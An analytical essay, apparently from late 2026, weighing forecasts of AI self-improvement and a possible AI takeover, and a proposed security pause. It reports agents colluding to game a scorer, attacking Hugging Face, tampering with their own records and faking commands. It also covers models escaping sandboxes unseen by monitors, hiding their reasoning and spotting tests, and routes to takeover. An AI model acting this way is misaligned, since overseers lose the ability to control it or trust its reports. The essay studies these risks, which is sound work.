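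Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted data it had not seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can raise scores for a year or two and then bring little further improvement, whereas a feedback loop keeps producing gains. Davidson accounts for this by treating some of the recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, as a sign that research effort produces more progress than he thought, which is fair only if researchers keep making such discoveries.

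Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR disclosed the redactions, took no payment beyond free use of the models, and wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes METR more trustworthy, but readers still have to trust its judgment in ruling out growth in training compute as the explanation.

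Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlighted another of METR's conclusions, that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) This conclusion matters more to Christiano's forecast than the doubling, which describes the past year, because he is predicting the next one. It is also harder to establish, because nobody at Anthropic can observe a bottleneck that would appear only at five times the old pace.

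Better measurements may not settle the question. On 20 November, METR published a second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on models available to the public. It concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so if the acceleration continues, good measurements will be hardest to get when people need them most.

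### What the mathematical results add

Christiano also pointed to mathematics, where systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of results in about a month. More followed after his interview. On 26 November Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

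This is strong evidence that AI systems can make discoveries that had eluded the best human minds for generations, and neither hype nor memorised answers can explain it. It is weaker evidence that AI can do AI research, because mathematics is barely limited by scarce chips and slow experiments, two of the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion. A model can try a thousand proofs in an afternoon and immediately check which ones work.

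Patel illustrated the limits of this ability in a discussion he published on 24 November, saying that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." The question is whether AI research is more like proving theorems or editing video. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argued that it is close enough to proving theorems. He was defending his own essay, which predicted superintelligence by 2030, rather than Christiano's shorter forecast.

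His critic Cindy Wu had objected on X that somebody has to define a measure of progress before a model can improve on it. She thought most of the work of building general AI was turning vague concepts into targets that a model cannot game. Patel replied that good targets already exist. A developer can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open problems in mathematics it can solve. He added that advances in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve machine translation, and the same design also works well for generating images.

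Wu also doubted that AI could simply automate the production of training data. Patel cited an experiment in which he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and learned to generate more of it artificially. Machine learning researchers can do this without being experts in medicine or law, so an AI system that could replace those researchers could presumably do it too. But the study used public datasets and covered only pre-training, so it provides little evidence about the tasks and graders that companies build for reinforcement learning, where Wu's worry about gaming is strongest.

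A different doubt came up on a panel that Patel had hosted in September. 张 reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten distinguished research with a clear target from open-ended research that changes what people aim at. His example was the decision to train a model to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, at a time when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. No existing score would have led researchers to that choice. If reaching superintelligence requires another such change of direction, AI systems that excel at raising scores could progress quickly with current methods and then stall.

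### If progress doubled, why is revenue growth slowing?

Patel put this question to Christiano. It is a good question because a company can tune a model to a benchmark, but customers will not keep paying for a tool that doesn't help them. Even forecasters who expect superintelligence soon take revenue seriously. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adopted revenue as one of two new ways to estimate when AI would automate coding.

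A company's percentage growth can fall even as it adds more revenue each year. If annual revenue goes from $10 billion to $30 billion and then to $75 billion, growth falls from 200% to 150%, but the company adds $20 billion in the first year and $45 billion in the second. Large companies nearly always grow more slowly in percentage terms. Slowing percentage growth is therefore compatible with customers finding AI more useful every month, although it still counts against the idea that usefulness is growing at an accelerating rate.

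Timing explains some of the remaining difference. METR measured models inside Anthropic, and a company can't earn money from a model until it releases it. Customers then need months to reorganise their work around it. These delays only postpone revenue, so if METR was right about the past year, revenue growth should pick up during 2027. If growth keeps falling while test scores keep climbing, the tests probably measure something narrower than people hoped.

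Christiano's forecast could still be right despite that, however, if AI learns to build better AI before it becomes good at anything else, as he suggested on CNN. Patel takes a similar view. He estimates that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and the well-defined coding tasks at which AI excels are a small fraction of that. He has argued for a year and a half that the models are less productive than people because they lack basic learning abilities that people have. An AI that transformed research at three companies but was mediocre at everything else would bring in little money until the research produced results, which on Christiano's timetable could be weeks before superintelligence.

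This reply removes revenue as a warning sign, along with most of the other economic changes that people outside the AI companies could see. Sceptics lose one of their best ways of testing the forecast and have to rely more on measurements like METR's, from which Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

Patel had considered market evidence before, in an interview with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes a section Patel titled "Flat token prices suggest scaling has been slow". Companies charge for their models by the token, which is a fragment of text. Larger models cost more to run, so steady prices may mean that the models have not grown much. This doesn't necessarily help the sceptics' case, because if models improved this quickly without getting much bigger, the gains must have come largely from better methods, which are what automated researchers would be working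 on.

### Would skills learned in a data centre carry over?

Patel spent two chapters of the interview on whether an AI system could learn to act in the world without practising there. Roboticists call this difficulty the sim-to-real gap. A robot that walks perfectly in a simulator may fall on a real floor because the simulator got the friction slightly wrong, and people and institutions are much harder to simulate than floors.

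The argument for a large gap is that nobody becomes good at negotiating, running a factory or commanding troops without practice, and AI companies have very little data that would let a model practise these things. Learning faster from each example helps only if the examples exist. On this view, automated research would produce a system that is brilliant at tasks a computer can grade, but general superintelligence would take years of slow, expensive work in real businesses. Beren Millidge, chief technical officer of the AI company Zyphra, made a similar argument at the September panel. When Patel asked what might have prevented an explosion by 2036, Millidge said that AI might excel on every benchmark and still be unable to cross this gap.

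Christiano believes that a system trained only in a data centre could still outcompete people. His reason is the title of one chapter, "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience". The system could learn to run a factory after it got there, provided it learned quickly, and a developer can train that ability in a data centre by giving the model one unfamiliar problem after another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made much the same argument to Patel later in the month. He expects current models' need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates.

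Unfamiliar video games are a fair test of whether an AI has a general ability to learn. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who doubts Christiano, still predicted that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

But a system can restart a game in a second, while a factory takes months to build. A general who loses a battle can't fight it again to see what would have worked. Thousands of copies of a model could share what each learned, which would help a great deal with tasks that many people do every day, such as sales calls or software support, but much less with rare events. Christiano's reply is therefore strongest for skills that a system can practise often and easily, and those may or may not be enough to overpower a government.

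### What other forecasters expect

Forecasters use different milestones, which makes them look further apart than they are. The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. Its next milestone is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, which is close to what Christiano means by superintelligence.

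| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | superintelligence | about a third by November 2027, if nobody slows down |
| AI Futures Project | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | full automation of AI research | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
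| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | above 50% before 2029 |
| Mowshowitz | superhuman AI researcher | below 50% in 2027, but not far below |
| Patel | superintelligence | expected by 2030 |
| Schulman | AI better than top experts at all computer work | three to four years from September 2026 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | median of 2040 |

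John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, was also on the September panel. He spoke before METR's report came out, so his estimate may have changed since.

Christiano's estimate of one-third is less of an outlier than the headlines about him suggest. The AI Futures Project's range of 35% to 65% covers almost 14 months. If the chance is the same every month, the low end of that range is about 31% over twelve months, so Christiano's estimate is near the low end of the group's opinion.

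Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to METR on 10 November, the day after Christiano's first lecture. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. The result astonished them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

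They then tried several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI has automated point to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median moved earlier, to February 2027. It moved later again when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

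Most of these methods are weakened by their dependence on Anthropic's data and METR's reading of it. Selecting the runs that match 1.7 treats a rough guess as a precise measurement. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and a noisy report then indicates that it happened, the model may be wrong, but the report may also be too high, so a careful forecaster should end up somewhere in between. The group warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

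The same group's other evidence is more mixed. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they found that measurable progress was behind its schedule. They first estimated that progress was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's path from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI could be speeding up research more than in the scenario even though measurable progress is slower, but that mismatch gives some reason to doubt a forecast based mainly on the speed-up.

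Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts moved in the right direction, but he worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He asked what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Still, he called it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

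Patel asked Erdil why he disagreed with the case Christiano had made in the earlier episode for extreme superintelligence soon. Erdil said he differed from both Christiano and Kokotajlo mainly in how likely he thought a software-only singularity was. This is an intelligence explosion that runs on a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and packs a decade of progress into perhaps six months. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and said the evidence did not justify more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

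That one assumption accounts for most of the difference between them. Erdil thinks a software-only singularity is nearly as likely as AI that outdoes every expert before 2029, so almost all of the probability he gives to early superintelligence comes from the feedback loop. Without the loop he expects much slower progress, so he can take 2027 seriously and still have a median of 2040. Someone who sees a 60% chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance that an explosion promptly follows, should put superintelligence at 48%. Lowering the 80% to 25% reduces the total to 15%, even if they still expect AI to become just as good at research.

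The date of automation also matters, especially for a forecast as short as Christiano's, but the evidence on it has improved quickly. Several of the AI Futures Project's methods put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028 by extending present trends, without assuming any further speedup from automation. There is much less evidence on the feedback loop. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period that METR studied, so nobody has yet seen how fast AI research can go when the number of researchers grows but computing power stays fixed.

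## Could AI systems take over, and would they try?

Superintelligence would not by itself end human control. AI systems would also have to try to take over and succeed before anyone stopped them. Christiano's reasons for expecting this come down to four claims, each of which builds on the one before:

1. Training rewards AI systems for scoring well, which is not quite the same as doing what their developers intended.
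2. Capable systems may therefore pursue goals that nobody chose, and human control may get in their way.
3. Many copies working together could gain control of the company that built them, then of infrastructure outside it, and finally of a government.
4. People would notice too late, or would be too divided over what was happening to act.

Hardly any critic has answered this argument as Christiano makes it. Steven Pinker's essay of 23 November criticizes the writer Scott Alexander and the *AI 2027* scenario, and Alexander's letter to Pinker came out a month before the Toronto lectures. The Effective Altruism Forum commenters who doubted that AI systems would soon have the means to take over were replying to an investigator of the Hugging Face attack. Erdil named Christiano when he talked to Kokotajlo, but only to disagree with him about speed. The critics' objections are still useful because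 the arguments they were answering share most of these claims.

### Does training teach AI systems to chase scores?

Field reports that in Toronto, Christiano and Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid. Human raters usually prefer the helpful answers, but a rater who can't follow a proof may give full marks to a wrong one that looks right, and training then reinforces whatever produced it.

The best evidence that this matters comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep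 apart had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them worked together on the attack.

The agents took four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task in the test, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They then spent days trying to trick the automatic scorer, because they expected it to check how they had got their answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer.

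The agents could already get the answers, so many people were wrong to assume they were there to steal them. Hopkins' retelling of Christiano's CNN account, in which one model tries to seize the machines grading it, is also too simple. The actual events support Christiano better than either version. An agent whose only goal was to find the answer could have stopped after four hours. These agents continued because their goal was an answer the scorer would accept.

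Nobody has shown where the behaviour came from, though. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour comes from particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Models also learn from human writing, which includes plenty about hackers who enjoy beating a system by unexpected means. If the agents were imitating people, better graders might not help much. OpenAI had also told the agents to break into software, so attacking a real company departed less from their task than it would for an agent that books flights.

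### Would they want power?

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with ambition. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and a system can have it without wanting to dominate anyone. He argued that humans often want to dominate others because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, and that engineers don't have to build machines the same way.

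Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't produce ambition, but Christiano doesn't claim it does. He thinks the motive would come from training. Pinker's explanation of human ambition even gives Christiano's view some support. Natural selection favoured any trait that left more descendants, and ambition often did. Reinforcement learning could produce unplanned goals in the same way. Models in training rarely compete for territory or food, though, so they are more likely to develop a drive for high scores than a drive to dominate. But if goals are separate from intelligence, making a system with bad goals smarter won't correct them.

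Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and set out four arguments in an open letter on 26 September. He argued first that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Any real system, he wrote, is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He pointed out that the models that are best at translation also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either. Psychologists have found similar correlations between mental abilities in rats and primates. He also reminded Pinker of a 2022 debate, when models couldn't add one trophy to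 two. Alexander had expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker had guessed that they wouldn't.

Alexander's argument is much the stronger in this exchange, but the exchange doesn't settle whether AI systems will seek power. A GPT-9 that was better than everyone at everything might still do exactly what people told it to.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the agents in the Hugging Face attack may just have been trying very hard to complete the task, and that sending messages, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. Christiano could accept this explanation, because a system can have a reason to control its grader without valuing power for its own sake. But an agent that cares only about its current task has nothing to gain from a plot that would take months, because the task will be over within a day.

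The agents at OpenAI were less narrow than that. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards in a personal capacity that they often helped one another with no benefit to their own tasks. Several ended their own runs early so that the group could learn something, and the larger projects continued after the agents that started them had finished. This is evidence that a group of agents can pursue goals that go beyond any one agent's task, but not that AI systems want to run a company or a country. The projects were aimed at the scorer, and Cotra noted that the agents weren't pursuing a long-term strategy.

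### Is the good behaviour of current models reassuring?

Patel identified a second important disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, besides the one about speed. They differed over how well future AI systems would treat people once those systems far outnumber and outthink them, and over how relevant it is that current systems mostly seem "pretty nice". Kokotajlo evidently isn't much reassured, since he expects misaligned AI systems to be in charge within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil is far less worried about the next few years, but that could be mostly because he thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely in that time.

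Anthropic has published some of the best evidence of good behaviour by AI models. Help Net Security reported in November that the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Anthropic had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop suggests that developers can train this kind of behaviour out of their models fairly quickly.

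The low rating is compatible with Christiano's warning because it covers an existing model, and he is most afraid of much more capable ones. The test also has a problem, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The good behaviour may still be genuine, but a pass is weaker evidence of that when the model has recognised the test.

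Testing one agent at a time also reveals little about how a thousand will behave together. At a rate of 3.1%, 1,200 agents working alone would include about 37 offenders, whereas about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 joined the attack. The two figures come from different companies' models and very different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, an agent on its own never finds a ready-made plan on a message board, or comes under pressure from other agents to do its share. (At least one agent at OpenAI resisted. It worked out that another was probably uploading malicious files, and refused to take part.)

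### Could they do it?

Christiano's scenario starts with rogue agents taking control of the AI company that built them. This is a sensible starting point because the company owns the computers they run on, is already handing them more and more of its work, and will train their successors. Agents that controlled the training could pass their goals on to the next model.

Cotra thinks the first step is close. At the end of August, she expected that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running inside the company without its knowledge or control. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of early 2026, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

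Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how AI systems would get from a hidden foothold to a takeover. One listed seven possible mechanisms, ranging from superhuman nanotechnology and a sudden robot coup to people simply giving AI systems everything they need, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra had predicted only the foothold by then, not the takeover.

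Her "50%" also measures inclination. She was comparing how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived people. Agents could reach the end of that scale and still control no army or power grid. The attack did show ability, since the agents ran research projects lasting several days and broke into a working company. But they took information from Hugging Face, which is much easier than keeping control of it while its owners try to remove them.

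The last step in Cotra's account depends on governments and militaries having come to rely on the AI systems, which seems unlikely to happen within a year. Christiano used to allow much more time for it. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees" until they had no other way to get it done. The AI systems together could then stop anyone who tried to undo the change, and they wouldn't need to seize power because people would already have handed it over. In the 2026 scenario, AI systems have to gain the same power in months, before people have handed most of it over.

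His answer, in the lecture that Gibbs covered, is that AI systems could recruit human allies, in which case they wouldn't need robots. There is a small precedent. According to Field, the agent in the UK test that Christiano described, which invented a second user, also hacked the email account of the person who maintained the code. This appears to be the incident in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which reports that agents took "sustained action against real people" in a small number of runs. But the agent was trying to get one piece of code past its maintainers. A coup would need thousands of people to cooperate, many of them knowingly, while others tried to expose it.

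Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A superintelligence in Christiano's sense would also outdo people at strategy and persuasion, so it could probably find a way to take over. The disagreement then returns to how soon anyone will build one. Pinker's point about observation and experiment is the best remaining objection for someone who accepts that one will exist soon. A system can't work out by thinking alone whether a particular colonel would obey a strange order, however clever it is. It would have to try giving the order, and every attempt would take time and might expose it.

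### Would people notice in time?

Hinton doubts that people could supervise a superintelligence. He told the Toronto audience that it would be like asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult. Companies give much of the work of supervising AI to other AI systems. One model monitors another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works, and flags any problems.

AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that monitoring AI systems is getting harder, and that some of the properties it depends on are weakening faster than expected. One problem is that models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong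 competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specific things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. For a newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT, the figure was 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, even though Anthropic's safeguards were switched off, so about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

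These results show what the models can do when instructed, but not whether they would try to escape on their own. AISI also has no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. Together with Anthropic's test, the results suggest that the newest Claude model is less inclined to break out than Mythos 5 was, but better at it than earlier models when someone asks it to.

A takeover would also require more than one escape. If it needed five separate steps, each with a 45% chance of succeeding unnoticed, the chance that all five would succeed is 0.45⁵, or about 2%. That chance would be less than one in 10,000 at 15% per step, and about 59% at 90% per step. Even a mediocre monitor is therefore a serious obstacle to a long secret campaign, but the protection weakens quickly as models improve. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that someone acts on the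 first alarm.

At OpenAI, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a single unauthorised board in less than a week. Although the agents were hardly hiding, investigators nearly missed that they had been tampering with their own records, discovering it only on the fifth day of a six-day investigation. In about 7% of the transcripts studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. These were small, fairly obvious attempts to fool the scorer, and the investigators found no sign that agents had managed to rewrite old logs. But they studied only the week up to 13 July and could not rule out that agents succeeded later. A monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches might also join in with them, as hundreds of agents did that week.

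Misaligned systems might also give themselves away by damaging the research they do. A chapter of Patel's conversation with Erdil and Kokotajlo is titled "Misalignment itself will slow down RSI", and the idea has some merit. If AI systems doing research fake their results, the next model won't be any better, and the company will want to know why. But this exposes only cheating that spoils the research, so it wouldn't catch a system that did excellent research and hid one thing.

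People noticed and responded to both of this summer's incidents. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests after its own agents misbehaved, and resumed most testing around the start of October with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks. Christiano said there is a reasonable chance that within a year or two AI progress will look risky enough for developers to want to slow down. He is more worried that they won't be able to by then than that they will fail to see the risk, partly because of model theft and partly because an AI system could set people against each other. Tests of monitors provide little evidence about either the security problem or the political one.

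### Which claim do the critics damage most?

The responses do the most damage to the claim that AI systems could go from controlling a company to controlling a country within months. The Hugging Face attack makes it hard to deny that some agents pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. It also weakens Pinker's reassurance about AI systems' motives, though it doesn't show that they want lasting power. The trend in monitoring favours Christiano too. But he supports the step from company to country with only a scenario and one small precedent, and in his own earlier account people had years to hand AI systems the means to take over.

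Christiano's figures for the coming year imply at least a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives and nobody slows down. If his four claims contribute equally, each must have about a 74% chance of being true given the ones before it, since 0.74⁴ ≈ 0.3. Someone who gives AI systems only a 25% chance of finding the means in time, but accepts the other three claims at 74%, gets about a 10% chance of takeover. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving that year, the overall risk is about 3%. Christiano's own estimate was 4% in September, when he was already worried enough to join OpenAI's board.

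## Should AI companies pause algorithm research until their security improves?

Christiano proposes that companies pause algorithm research until they can keep thieves out, so that developers will still be able to stop later. According to Constantin, the pause covers both pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

During a pause, companies could still sell their existing models and move their algorithm researchers to security or alignment. It is less clear whether they could train larger models with existing methods. On the podcast Christiano talked about algorithms, but in Toronto he had also spoken against training bigger models. A company that stops its algorithm research but keeps buying chips will still improve its models, only more slowly.

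The pause would last as long as the security work, possibly six to 12 months. Christiano, who concedes that few people share his view, said the chances of a pause depend on the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, but didn't say whether anyone there supports one. By his own logic, a pause at those two companies may not be enough, because a thief needs to break into only one leading company. Any other company with comparable methods, such as Google, would also have to pause or already be secure.

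### Why stop before anything has gone wrong?

A company that has automated its research might discover, after three months of rapid progress, that its models have been faking safety results. Its staff would want to halt everything until they knew why. But if a foreign government had copied the weights, it could carry on from where the company stopped, and if it had copied only the methods, it could train its own model. Halting would then only change who builds the dangerous system. As Patel put it, the companies could no longer slow down "even if they saw their models going off the rails".

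Fixing a company's security takes months, and an intelligence explosion might be over by then, so the work has to be done before one starts.

This is a good argument for urgent security work, but it doesn't show that research has to stop in the meantime. A company could do both at once and hope to finish the security work first. If that work takes the full 12 months, Christiano's forecast implies a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives before the company is secure. If it takes six months and the monthly risk is constant, the chance is about 18% (1 − (2/3)^0.5). Erdil's forecast of 20% before 2029 implies about 5% over six months. Doing both at once could therefore be reasonable under Erdil's forecast, but it would be a large risk under Christiano's.

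Another of Christiano's reasons not to wait is that a company can't take back a stolen idea. If it invents a much better training method this winter and secures its systems next summer, a thief who got in during the spring still has the method. A pause limits how much more there is to steal, though it can't protect what the company already knows.

People in AI safety have worried about this for years. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) includes a discussion with Nick Joseph of Anthropic about whether weak security makes it impossible to train human-level AI responsibly. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 6 December 2026) addressed people who want America to win the AI race. American companies often justify racing by the need to stay ahead of China, and Harjas argued that the theft of an automated researcher would wipe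 out their lead just when they wanted to use it to work on safety. Harjas thought the companies should not be allowed to push the frontier until they can withstand state-backed hackers.

### How easily could somebody steal the research?

Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The intruders reached the messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, and Christiano said they had enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work.

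Patel brought up a similar case, in which outside researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's internal code. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* identifies them as three people from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. Harjas writes that the break-in happened in July and that the researchers took control of two employee accounts. They proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's code as proof of the break-in, according to the headline of a Tom's Hardware report that Harjas links to.

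These cases are strong evidence that outsiders can steal methods. A training method may fit into a few pages of notes or a few thousand lines of code, and people discuss it on Slack. But the weights of a leading model are an enormous file that few employees need to copy, and a company can watch for large transfers. An intruder who reached the code could not necessarily have taken the weights too. Neither case shows that a foreign state has stolen anything, but if three researchers could get in, it is hard to believe that a large intelligence agency couldn't.

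The length of the pause depends on whom a company has to keep out. Christiano's guess of six to 12 months sounds plausible for stopping amateurs, but the argument is mostly about governments. RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights, whose summary Patel's transcript links to, distinguishes five levels of security, and only the highest is meant to stop the most capable states. The older essay *We're Not Ready* warned that information security at AI companies "won't be a quick fix". If the work takes three times as long as Christiano guesses, companies would have to choose between pausing for up to three years and restarting with security that a determined state could still defeat.

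Some methods would also spread without any theft. Christiano complained partly about work that "can be very loosely diffused even normally", and people in the industry often change jobs, taking what they know with them. Jacob Coxon did pre-training research at both OpenAI and Anthropic within three years, according to his resignation post, reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). Better security would do little to prevent this kind of spread, although a pause would leave fewer new ideas to spread.

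### Is it too early?

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel's 27 November episode, which has a chapter on Erdil's view, is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The worry is that a pause won't last if most people see no reason for it, and that nobody will be able to get another one later. Kokotajlo, on the same episode, was far more worried about waiting.

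*ai pause the case for asap*, an essay by someone who disagrees with Erdil's side, sets out the usual reasons for delaying a pause. These are that a later pause would give safety researchers more advanced AI to work with, that people may have limited "pausing credit" and should save it for when it counts, that the public may turn against AI safety if a pause happens and no disaster seems to have been close, and that the models aren't dangerous yet. The essay's main reply is that nobody can stop an industry at the exact moment a pause becomes necessary, since stopping takes time and the models improve while people argue about it.

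Most of these reasons apply less to a pause for security than to a pause for alignment. More advanced AI might be essential for working out how to align a superintelligence, but a company doesn't need it to restrict who can read its code. The results of a security pause could also be tested, by having testers try to break in before and after. As for credit, a first pause might make a second one easier, because the companies would have worked out how to do it and seen that they survived. Part of Christiano's case is that the models aren't dangerous yet, because he wants the safeguards working before anyone needs them.

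*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Public opinion may therefore not be the obstacle that Erdil fears, but the poll is still compatible with Erdil's point that people don't understand what is at stake. People can want AI to slow down because of jobs or electricity bills, neither of which a pause in algorithm research would help much, without believing that AI might take over. Smith argued in September that AI safety campaigners still had to make sceptics, and China, "properly scared".

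His objection is also much stronger against a law than against a voluntary pause by the companies. Congress would need voters' support to stop an industry for years, but a company can pause its own research for six months to improve its security without anyone's permission.

### Would a pause only help rivals?

Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and that half of their progress comes from better algorithms and half from more chips and other sources. Stopping algorithm research would halve their pace. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, a six-month pause would shrink the American lead to three months, and a 12-month pause would eliminate it.

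Defenders of the pause sometimes answer that a lead anyone can steal isn't worth having. This only partly answers the objection, because thieves could also steal existing methods during the pause. The pause would certainly shrink the lead, and it wouldn't protect the rest until the security work was done. In return, it would greatly reduce the chance that the companies build superintelligence while it could still be stolen. On Christiano's forecast, that chance is about 18% over six months, so the companies would give up three months of lead to remove most of that risk. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the lead is for. Someone who wants the lead in order to slow down safely later should accept the trade, because a lead that disappears in the middle of an intelligence explosion wouldn't help them do that.

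The example probably exaggerates how much a pause would help Chinese companies catch up. They learn a lot from American methods through papers, people who change jobs and break-ins, so they would also slow down somewhat if American companies stopped discovering new ones.

A thief would also need chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 6 November) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. A training run that took three months in Tennessee would take about 43 months in Inner Mongolia (3 ÷ 0.07). However, the estimate compares only two sites, and a government could combine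 several.

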